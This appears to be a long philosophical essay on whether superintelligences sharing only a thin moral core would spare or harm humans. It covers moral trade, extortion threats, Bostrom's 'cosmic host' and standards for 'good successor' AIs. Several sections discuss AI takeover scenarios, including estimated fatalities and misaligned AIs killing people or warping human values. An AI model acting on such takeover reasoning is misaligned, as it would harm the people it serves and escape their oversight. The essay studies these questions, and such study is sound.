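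Another commenter replied that he loathed factory farming and wished chickens well, but would not mind a future with no chickens in it. This is a good objection, because much human kindness towards animals consists of not wanting them to suffer, and a superintelligence with that attitude to humans might let us die out. But Christiano more specifically meant trying to understand what the creatures themselves want and acting on it.

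Soares accepted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying our preferences in precisely the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doubted that an AI would satisfy them in that way. He suspected that if humans met a young alien species, they would rather teach it the meaning of friendship than give it what it wanted. An AI might likewise improve us according to values we don't share.

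Christiano answered that ordinary people who want to help someone ask first, and try something else if the person hates the idea. Avoiding an outcome that humans would consider as bad as murder doesn't require a perfect theory of what they would want after ideal reflection. This seems right about the worst mistakes. Soares replied that people might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, as when a teenager acts on a foolish philosophy and can't undo the result. But he said the discussion had moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI would keep humans around and warp them rather than kill them, as he had expected.

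Yudkowsky has concentrated on the simpler point that a superintelligence won't spare us just because it easily could. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he compared asking a superintelligence for Earth's share of sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault can easily afford it, but he won't send you the money unless he wants to. This is a good reply to people who think we will be spared merely because space is big, but it doesn't answer Christiano, who was arguing that AIs might want to spare us a little.

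Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of its eventual resources. Keeping only digital copies of people might use a trillionth. The notes give about a 70 per cent chance that AIs would have some small motivation to keep humans alive and that it would be enough to stop their industry from killing most people. This motivation might come partly from trade with other powerful beings rather than from kindness. The notes still expect about half of all people to die in a takeover, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction, partly because killing people might help the AIs seize power. They describe these figures as guesses.

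Whether an AI that cares slightly about humans would spare them depends on what caring slightly means. A reader commenting on the notes imagined an AI that loses 1 unit of value for every human it kills and gains 1,000 from every star it uses. Suppose that sparing humanity meant giving up a ten-billionth of the 10²² reachable stars. The AI would lose a trillion stars, worth 10¹⁵ units, but would lose only 8 × 10⁹ units by killing all eight billion people. It would therefore kill everyone, even though it cares about each of us. It would spare humanity only if each life were worth more to it than about 125 stars. An agent that set aside a billionth of its resources for others, however rich it became, would spare humanity easily. Christiano had this second kind of concern in mind, but a small κ in the formula G + κW could easily produce the first kind.

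In the supplement to their 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, Soares and Yudkowsky also argue that an AI's wants would interfere with one another. People who love nature would probably still get rid of the parasites that eat animals alive if they had the power. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to change us. The book describes caring about humans in the right way as "a small, narrow target".

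This worry applies less to agents who share a moral principle than to an AI that happens to be fond of people. The principle requires them to give weight to what humans want, and humans mostly don't want a machine to edit them. But if the agents give the principle only slight weight, a strong enough wish to improve us could still override it.

Even if Christiano is right, slight concern would secure a good life only for the people it covers. If the agents spend a billionth of the universe's resources on what people want and turn the rest into crystals, everyone alive might be delighted, but on a view where value is linear in resources, the future would have at most about a billionth of the value it could have had.

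## Bargaining between agents who share only part of morality

An agent that spends only a billionth of its resources on what others want might do more for them if they offered it something in return. The agents in the scenario have plenty of reasons to trade because their goals are very different. Bargaining might therefore produce some of the value that their moral agreement leaves out.

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animal suffering, while her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty but thinks animals don't matter morally. She agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to the poor, and in return he stops eating meat. Both think this makes the world better, though neither has changed the other's mind. Even people on opposite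 sides of an issue can trade. If Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that defends gun rights and Christopher plans to give the same amount to one that campaigns for gun control, their donations will roughly cancel out, so both would rather the $2,000 went to Oxfam.

Paul has to trust that Victoria is donating, and that she wouldn't have donated the money anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make unbreakable contracts possible, which would deal with the first problem. The second is harder, because a crystal-maker that had already decided to switch to painless workers could keep quiet about it and sell the switch to someone who hates suffering.

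### A small group that wants the best future

Suppose all the agents share the thin core and a few also hold the right view of what is worth creating. Forethought considers this kind of partial agreement, followed by trade, the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future if such futures are a narrow target. A millionaire who badly wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can buy most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because most other owners care less about them. A small group that cares about distant galaxies might acquire most of them in the same way.

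Suppose the majority wants a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and is almost indifferent to everything else, while a small group of utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible everywhere. The utilitarians start with a millionth of all resources, including 20,000 of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. They trade their part of the Milky Way for the majority's share of the other galaxies. The majority now has the whole Milky Way, and by the utilitarians' standard, the value of the future has risen from about 0.000001 to almost 1.

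The two views are compatible because their holders value different locations. Views can also be compatible if one group wants planets to live on and another wants beautiful nebulae left alone, or if one wants resources soon and the other is happy to wait. Agents can also trade when their attitudes to risk differ. If nobody can find out in advance whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy, a cautious agent might sell its claim to a bolder one. Sometimes the same resources can satisfy two views at once. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could build a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

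In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) are more optimistic about trade than Moorhouse and MacAskill, who worry that whoever reaches space first will keep it. They point out that Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Trade moves resources to whoever values them most, regardless of who had them first, but in a market that means whoever is willing and able to pay the most. Goldstein and Salib accept that more wealth does not always mean more welfare, and they rely on democratic governments to redistribute wealth. Superintelligences that share only a thin moral core have no obvious reason to set up such a government, or to give humans a vote in it.

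Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some mutually beneficial deals have to be made early, while the parties are uncertain about the same things. Two agents who don't know which of them will end up with most of the galaxies might agree to share them, but once they know, the winner has no reason to agree to this. The agents in the scenario have already reflected for a long time, so they may have missed some of these deals.

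### When both sides want everything

Agents gain much less from trade when their values are linear in resources and don't depend on where or when the resources are used. Suppose a crystal-maker and an agent that wants only pleasure each own half the universe. Without a deal, each gets half of its maximum. The only way for both to do better is to make something that serves both goals, such as crystals that are also happy minds. If filling the universe with these would give each agent a fraction h of its maximum, both gain only if h is above 0.5, and neither can more than double what it had.

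The terms are much worse for a small minority. If the pleasure-seeker owns a millionth of the universe, it can offer the crystal-maker at most a millionth more matter, so the crystal-maker will make its crystals happy only if doing so means losing less than about a millionth of them. That would be a very good bargain if happy crystals were almost as easy to make as ordinary ones, but there is no particular reason to expect this.

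Agents with nearly identical views may have the least to gain from bargaining, so agents that come to agree on more of morality could have less to trade. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Claudia can make a good deal with either of them, but Annie and Bob can't do much for each other because both think nobody can worship two gods at once. The two utilitarians who disagree about which minds are happiest are in the same position as Annie and Bob.

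If the right view is linear, its supporters will have to compete for galaxies with everyone whose wants are linear, including people who want endless copies of themselves or shrines to themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess very roughly that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear wants as among people in general. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, then altruists would make up about one in a hundred of those competing for the galaxies. If resources and bargaining power were spread evenly among the competitors, altruists would get about a hundredth of the galaxies, and the future would score only about 0.01 even if they all agreed on what to create.

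### Paying together for something everyone values slightly

Shared values make another kind of deal possible. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the example of a million people who each own a galaxy. Each values a galaxy of simulations of herself a thousand times as much as a galaxy of some good that they all value, such as flourishing civilisations. Acting alone, each person makes simulations. If they all agree to create the shared good instead, each gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of something she values a thousandth as much, so she is a thousand times better off by her own standard.

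This could greatly strengthen a weak core against suffering. Recall the agent with a λ of 0.000001, which chose plan A and caused 1,000 units of suffering to gain an extra 0.01 units of G. Suppose N such agents face the same choice and each cares about suffering wherever it happens. If one switches to plan B alone, it loses 0.01 and gains only 0.001. If all N switch together, each still loses 0.01 but gains 0.001 × N, so the deal is worthwhile for each with eleven or more agents. With a million agents, each would behave as if its λ were a million times higher.

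But every agent would prefer the others to switch while it stuck with plan A. Governments solve this problem by taxing everyone. Voluntary contracts are less reliable. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs will fail if a single agent refuses. If only 90 per cent have to sign, each agent will be tempted to let the others do so. An agent might even rewrite its own values so that it no longer cared about suffering, and then nobody could expect it to contribute.

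The deal also works only for things the agents already value. Agents that only refuse to cause suffering themselves would have no reason to offer others anything to avoid it. And if the agents share nothing except a dislike of suffering, the best they can do together is a universe full of crystals made without suffering. If they also shared even a slight wish for flourishing lives, they could achieve far more, provided there were enough of them and they could enforce the agreement.

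### Threats

An agent can also get what it wants by threatening to make things worse. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless he gives her some of his resources. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that the payoffs resemble those of ordinary bargaining, since both are better off if Bob pays than if Alice carries out her threat. But whether or not he pays, Bob will probably be worse off than if Alice had never existed.

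Even if only a few threats are carried out, they could do enormous damage. Suppose that a share t of all resources goes into carrying out threats, that people use the rest perfectly, and that bad things count w times as much as good ones. The future is then worth (1 − t) − wt. If t is 1 per cent, the future is worth 0.98 when w is 1, 0.89 when w is 10, and −0.01 when w is 100, which is slightly worse than extinction.

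The table shows how likely Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade is to lead to a mostly-great future, depending on which moral view is correct. The middle column assumes that carrying out threats uses a small but meaningful share of resources.

| Correct moral view | With some carried-out threats | With none |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, goods and bads joint, bads not much weightier | Likely | Likely |
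| Bounded, goods and bads joint, bads much weightier | Unlikely | Much better prospects |
| Bounded, goods and bads separate | Unlikely | Much better prospects |
| Linear, bads not much weightier | Uncertain, probably unlikely | Probably unlikely |
| Linear, bads much weightier | Unlikely | Probably unlikely |

A shared ban on gratuitous suffering would help in some cases. If torturing the animals after Bob refuses to pay would gain Alice nothing, the suffering would be gratuitous even by her standards. If she sincerely accepts the ban, she won't torture them, and Bob can safely ignore her threat. But she may want a reputation for keeping her word so that her next victim pays, and then the suffering would serve a purpose. Or she could build a machine that carries out the threat automatically, expecting that Bob will give in and nobody will suffer. The contracts that make trade easier could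 also make it easier to commit to such threats. A shared core that forbade agents to use suffering as leverage would be much safer.

The shared core also makes agents vulnerable to extortion. A threat to torture digital minds could work on an agent that cares about suffering, but not on one that cares only about making crystals. The more an agent cares, the more it will give up to prevent the torture. If the agents with the best values are also the least willing to make threats, they could lose most of their resources even if nobody ever carries out a threat.

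Laws against extortion might help, but it is hard to say what they should forbid. Bob breaks no law by telling Alice he will be sad unless she gives him money, even if his sadness would distress her. Ordinary moral trade can also encourage bad behaviour. Ord imagines someone who starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He thinks people would stop making such offers if the offers did more harm than good. That is reasonable when the worst result is that some people eat more meat, but less so when a crystal-maker could plan a factory with a billion suffering workers and wait for an offer to change the plan.

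Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, suggests giving an agent an extra goal that doesn't otherwise matter, so that others threaten that goal instead of the ones that do. Bob might come to care about preventing Alice from burning her own money as much as he cares about preventing her from hurting animals. Alice could then threaten to burn her money, and no animal would suffer if she carried out the threat. Researchers have tried to train language models to respond to threats this way. But Bob could still lose his resources, and the approach works only if Alice chooses the harmless threat.

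### Many powerful agents, none of them with your values

Trade helps only those who have something to offer. Carlsmith has looked for a convincing reason to think that a future with many powerful agents would be safer than one with a single ruler, even for those with no power of their own, and has not found one, though people often feel that it would be. If one agent with the wrong values would fill the universe with paperclips, several might fill it with paperclips, staples and drawing pins. They might also merge their goals to gain the most from trade, and then act much like a single agent.

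He considers the idea that rivals would stop one another from optimising too hard, and that this might produce something healthier than any of them would create alone. He thinks the idea is worth exploring but can't think of a compelling example, and it is unclear why the result would be better by the standards of someone whose values none of them shares. Having more agents makes it more likely that one of them has your values, but an exact match would still be a remarkable coincidence.

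Humans who mainly want to keep the Earth need only one agent that cares about them enough to protect them and is strong enough to do it, even if its values don't exactly match theirs. If each of 100 agents independently has a 1 per cent chance of being like this, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is. Having more agents therefore makes a protector more likely, which seems a good reason to prefer many agents to one, at least for people with modest wants. But it also makes it more likely that some agent would torment people or use them as hostages.

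### Bostrom's cosmic norms

Weak parties would be safer if strong ones followed rules that protected the weak. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests such rules may already exist. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more very powerful beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be advanced alien civilisations, superintelligences, gods, or whoever runs the simulation if we live in one. Just as clubs and countries have norms, the host may have norms for the whole cosmos, and Bostrom thinks humans should approach these norms with humility.

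These norms could come from convergence, if advanced societies all develop similar values or if AIs that escape their makers' control mostly go wrong in the same direction. They could also come from coordination between beings who want different things. Civilisations that meet could negotiate rules, as countries do. Those too far apart to meet could predict one another's choices and adjust their own. Even two sides at war might both want an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop.

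A critical essay from 2026 set out what this proposal assumes. The civilisations must be rational in some recognisable sense, able to coordinate over vast distances, and concerned about what happens far away. Their preferences must give others a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover those preferences. Each assumption is open to doubt. Some civilisations might hide or not care about anyone else. Messages between distant stars take centuries or longer, and nobody could easily check what a civilisation was doing deep inside its own territory. Predicting a stranger's choices works best when the stranger thinks like you, and aliens may not.

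The essay also distinguishes norms, which last because several parties expect one another to follow them, from domination, in which one party can impose a rule while giving up almost nothing. Like Hart's minimum rules, norms that emerge from bargaining among equals might protect only those equals. A powerful civilisation might still support rules that protect the weak if it feared meeting a stronger one someday. It loses that reason once it is confident that no stronger civilisation exists, or that none will ever learn how it behaved.

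Bostrom allows that the norms might let each civilisation use some of the resources it controls for its own purposes. Its influence over the norms could depend on a vote, and he lists several ways to count the votes, including one per person, one per civilisation and one per joule of available energy. Humanity would count as much as any other civilisation if each had one vote, but it could count for far less if votes depended on energy use. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and a civilisation that used all the light of a star like the Sun would have about 20 trillion votes for each one of ours.

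Humans might do reasonably well even so, because they are easily satisfied. Bostrom points out that we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. An agent that values resources linearly would be indifferent. Stronger civilisations might therefore prefer us as neighbours to an agent that always wants more, though they would still need a reason to give us anything.

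## Whose standard should judge such a future

Suppose nobody within reach suffers any more. Humans died out peacefully long ago, after having fewer and fewer children, and conscious descendants of the crystal-maker fill the galaxies. They spend their lives growing and studying crystals with an absorbed satisfaction no human has ever felt. They have no friends, children, music or jokes, and they take no interest in one another.

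Most people would probably say this future isn't good, but the crystal-growers would disagree. We could judge it by at least five standards, which lead to different conclusions.

| Standard | Verdict on the crystal-growers' future |
|---|---|
| Present human values | Harmless but bleak for most people, though some would welcome so much contentment |
| Human values after reflection | Excellent for someone who ends up caring only about pleasure, mostly a waste for someone who still cares about love |
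| The superintelligences' own values | Close to ideal |
| The shared core alone | Nothing wrong with it, but no better than an empty universe |
| A complete moral truth, if there is one | Unknown |

What people conclude on reflection depends on which influences on their values they decide to keep. *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* quotes the economist Robin Hanson on two extremes. One person might endorse every accident that shaped her. Another might see herself as a product of natural selection and reject as random error anything that won't help her descendants win. The second person might admire the crystal-growers for having spread so far.

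Many people may not want to live by their reflective values. Forethought gives the example of buying your partner a birthday present. You may suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you would no longer see why your partner's interests should come before a stranger's, but you would probably still buy the present.

### Is the core all of morality?

The crystal-growers' future has no faults by the standard of the shared core. How much that matters depends on whether objective morality contains anything beyond that core.

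If objective morality doesn't require the things humans value, a future without them lacks nothing that objectively matters. Humans can still dislike that future, but their complaint comes from partiality, like a preference for one's own language. Such a preference can still give them a reason to act. Someone who wants the future to contain her grandchildren is not making a mistake. And if morality only forbids suffering, it gives nobody grounds to object if humans fill the galaxies with music, provided they cause no suffering. Humans who still had some influence would be morally free to steer towards the future they preferred.

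If morality contains more than the core, the superintelligences have found only part of it. Anyone who believes this needs to explain why minds so much better than ours at almost everything else would miss the rest.

Superintelligences that recognise that suffering is bad but miss the value of friendship might lack evidence of that value. Perhaps a mind can recognise it only if it has had a friend. But then it would be odd that the same minds discovered that suffering is bad, unless they had suffered themselves.

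The agents might also have avoided learning some moral truths. Forethought suggests that if moral beliefs motivate by themselves, people may prefer not to learn truths that would make them act against their own interests, which could be why some of us dislike lectures about giving to charity. The crystal-maker has a reason to stop inquiring into morality once it has accepted the ban on pointless suffering, because ideals would interfere with its plans more than prohibitions do. This explanation fits less well with the assumption that the agents reflect for a long time, though an agent could reflect for a million years and still avoid one topic.

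Or perhaps the superintelligences' agreement had little to do with truth and came from similar training or a useful treaty. In that case, we can't infer the limits of morality from the limits of what they agree on.

These explanations affect how confident humans should remain in their own values. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that friendship is an objective good, and a 10 per cent chance that superintelligences would believe it is even if it isn't. If they would have an 80 per cent chance of discovering that friendship is good if it is, their failure to believe so should lower your confidence to about 18 per cent. But if only social animals can easily see the value of friendship, so that superintelligences would have just a 30 per cent chance of discovering it, your confidence should fall only to about 44 per cent.

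### A moral truth that few people would like

A complete moral truth might not favour humans either. Forethought argues that if moral realism is true, the correct view would probably strike most people as weird or even alien. Facts that don't depend on anybody's wishes are more likely to differ from what people already want. Explaining the arguments to people might not help much. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

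The true morality could therefore rank the crystal-growers' future above common-sense utopia, perhaps because their absorption in crystals is worth far more than ordinary happiness. Humans who feel that something is missing from that future would then be mistaken.

There must be some limit to how far the moral truth could differ from what we believe. Our considered moral judgements are most of the evidence we have for any moral theory, so a theory on which torture is good would have almost nothing in its favour. Surprises seem more likely about minds and experiences unlike any we know, because we have few firm judgements about them. Unfortunately, most of what superintelligences might create would be unfamiliar in this way.

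An anti-realist doesn't have to worry about an alien moral truth. For her, judging a future means judging it by her own values, after whatever reflection she endorses. She can sincerely call the crystal-growers' future a waste, whether or not they agree. But she can't say that they have overlooked a fact about value, or assume that other humans would reach her verdict.

Forethought sets out three possibilities. Reflective beings with different starting points might hardly converge at all. Humans might converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. Or a fairly large share of humans, aliens and AIs might all converge. The second possibility is popular, and people who speak of "human values after reflection" seem to assume it. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it less plausible than the other two, since human preferences alone would probably not bring even two classical utilitarians to the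 same view of the best future. Anything that could, such as much better arguments for one view, would probably persuade aliens and AIs too.

MacAskill expects his own standard to depend on how widely minds converge morally. He thinks he is more likely to end up with strong preferences about the whole cosmos if minds of all kinds converge, and he expects his values to stay closer to common sense if hardly any do.

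### Do humans share a standard?

Yudkowsky judges the future by human values and thinks everybody else does too, including people who say they would be happy for beings nothing like us to inherit the galaxies. In *Value is Fragile*, he welcomes the idea of a civilisation whose pleasures he couldn't share and whose members' lives he couldn't understand. But, like Soares, he regards welcoming such a civilisation as a human value that most possible minds would lack. Improving our values, rather than just changing them at random, requires a criterion of improvement, which he thinks exists in "our brains alone".

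Using human values to defend human values is circular, but Yudkowsky would reply that everyone has to judge by some set of values. His claim about our brains is a bigger problem. Human brains also contain arithmetic, and aliens may well have discovered it too. Someone who expects superintelligences to find moral truths rejects this claim, so Yudkowsky needs a separate argument for it, perhaps an evolutionary one like Street's.

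The crystal-growers may also meet his standard, even if they have no friends. He would prefer a civilisation of conscious beings who enjoy varied experiences, care about something beyond their own pleasant feelings, and learn, discover and choose freely, though he warns that these short phrases leave out a lot of detail. The crystal-growers are conscious, enjoy themselves and study real crystals, so they may meet every condition if they keep discovering new kinds and are free to stop.

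In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith argues that the fragility argument should also apply to differences between people, because the argument, as he states it, sets no lower limit on how small a difference in values can ruin a future under extreme optimisation. Classical and negative utilitarians have the same sort of brains and often belong to the same blogging communities, but given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would leave it empty. Egoists differ even more, since each wants good things for themselves.

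Someone who followed this reasoning to the end would trust only her present self with the future. She would rule out everyone else, and even herself a year from now, because by then reading a book or falling in love might have slightly changed her values.

Carlsmith doesn't endorse this view. He thinks many humans would create a future far better than paperclips, and he is wary of judging people by what they would do with absolute power. Humans have never had identical values, and they get along partly because checks and balances keep anyone from remaking the world alone. But people who believe that value is fragile still face an awkward choice. If small differences in values ruin everything, humans have no common standard by which to condemn the crystal-growers. Otherwise, an AI whose values are only slightly wrong might do quite well.

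A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that if adding powerful beings with different values were always bad for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too. This is a good objection where people have to trade and obey laws, but it is less reassuring about agents powerful enough to avoid doing either.

Moorhouse and MacAskill don't think the argument recommends seizing as much power as possible. In their example, nobody converges and you hold a billionth of the world's power. A lifetime of successful power-seeking might multiply your share by a hundred, raising the value of the future from a hundred-millionth to a millionth of what you could achieve with all the power. They think that if minds of all kinds converge, you could do more good than this by making human survival very slightly more likely.

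### Should humans defer?

Bostrom thinks that insisting on our own norms at all costs could be arrogant. If there is a cosmic host and it has norms, he sees several possible moral reasons to respect them.

The host's norms, or idealised versions of them, might be part of what morality is. But if the superintelligences are the host and their norms define morality, they make their future good by approving of it. By the same reasoning, slavery would have been right wherever slave-owners set the norms. Idealising the norms might avoid this, but someone then has to decide what counts as an improvement, which raises Yudkowsky's question about the criterion again.

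We might also have ordinary moral reasons to go along with the host. Bostrom compares this to following the rules in somebody else's house, or leaving a train window open because the others in the sleeping compartment want it open. These are good reasons for behaving considerately, and they aren't circular. But these reasons don't settle whether the crystal-growers' future is good, since a guest can follow the house rules and still think the house is badly run.

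Finally, the host might know better than we do. Bostrom asks why our species, with its peculiar evolution and troubled history, should be more reliable about morality than beings who outdo us in nearly every other field. This is the best argument for humility if there is a moral truth and the host has tried to find it. Its skill in physics would be poor evidence that it has tried. An anti-realist would reply that the host could know better only about facts that would help her apply her own values.

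Bostrom accepts that, without direct communication, even a humble person may have no access to the host's moral opinions except through their own thinking about morality. He still finds it useful to imagine how things look to an observer with no stake in them. Such an observer might ask humans why jokes matter more than crystals, but she could just as well ask the crystal-growers why crystals matter.

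### Descendants and good successors

Hanson argues in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that AIs are literally humanity's children and that people should regard them that way. He reasons that culture now influences human behaviour more than DNA does, and AIs are inheriting human culture, including love, laughter, art and law. Natural selection also favours creatures that favour their descendants, even very different ones, so he thinks fighting AIs for being strange is an evolutionary mistake.

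In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson says that the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit the most from us, most need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants, and seem likely to spread widely. The crystal-growers have spread very successfully, but they have inherited very little from us.

Readers objected that calling AIs descendants doesn't show why anyone should care about them. They are right, because natural selection only explains what spreads, and crystals might spread just as successfully as music. Calling the winners worthy because they won would be circular. The love and laughter that AIs might inherit are a much better reason to welcome them, but this reason relies on present human values.

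Hanson also argues that human descendants would fail the test people set for AIs. *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* notes that human cultures have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years, about as fast as technology and the economy. Hanson expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so, which would soon give us descendants with very different values even without AI. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson 2025) adds that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument proves too much, because it would condemn any descendants changed by selection or training.

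This is a fair challenge to anyone who objects to changed values only when machines hold them. But Carlsmith, in an essay about Hanson's criticisms, replies that if future humans' values would horrify us even after full reflection, we have a reason to steer the future more. He too is uncomfortable, though, with controlling what later people value.

Hanson asks whether we're glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith answers that almost everyone is glad to have the values they have. Beings who wanted to maximise suffering would also be glad that nobody had given them kinder values. He thinks we should ask instead whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they didn't make us more Greek. If Aristotle would have agreed on reflection that slavery was wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standard. This is a better test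 because the successors can't pass it just by approving of themselves. The crystal-growers would pass if humans would be glad of their lives after fully understanding them.

Christiano's test also starts from the values of those who hand over control. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it the world than take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an AI that tries to do what humans want. If extinction is worth 0, the successor's future must be worth more than 90 per cent as much as the future humans would get from that AI.

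*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* summarises Christiano's reasoning. He separates whether an AI can suffer, and so deserves our concern, from whether its preferences are good. The crystal-growers could deserve kindness without deserving control of the galaxies. He also thinks people who compare AIs to children should consider comparing them to powerful companies, which few of us would trust to run the universe. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that people may be biased in the other direction, expecting little value from unaligned AIs because they picture a paperclip maximiser.

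Christiano bases part of his case on the golden rule. In his thought experiment, a civilisation simulates another and hands over its world only if the simulated civilisation would do the same in its place. If every kind civilisation did this, they would in effect swap worlds, and ruthless ones would gain nothing. A successor could pass this test without caring about music or jokes, but the crystal-growers would probably fail because they take no interest in anyone else. The golden rule is a human value too, so the test isn't neutral. A civilisation willing to swap also might not do anything worthwhile with its new world.

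People also disagree about how human a great future has to be. In a *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse contrasts those who want the future to stay recognisably human with those who think a great future must be radically different. He gives Daniel Faggella's idea of a "worthy successor" as an example of the second view. Faggella interviews researchers about this idea on his podcast, The Trajectory, and Hanson's main requirement is in the title of his episode, *A Successor Must be Adaptive*.

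Moorhouse also describes a more modest standard, by which you keep roughly your present values and consider the future great if your own part of the universe is the way you want it and nothing morally repugnant happens elsewhere. By this standard, there would have been nothing wrong with having the crystal-growers as neighbours if some humans had still existed. Moorhouse thinks views like this are harder to defend than they first appear, but not hopeless.
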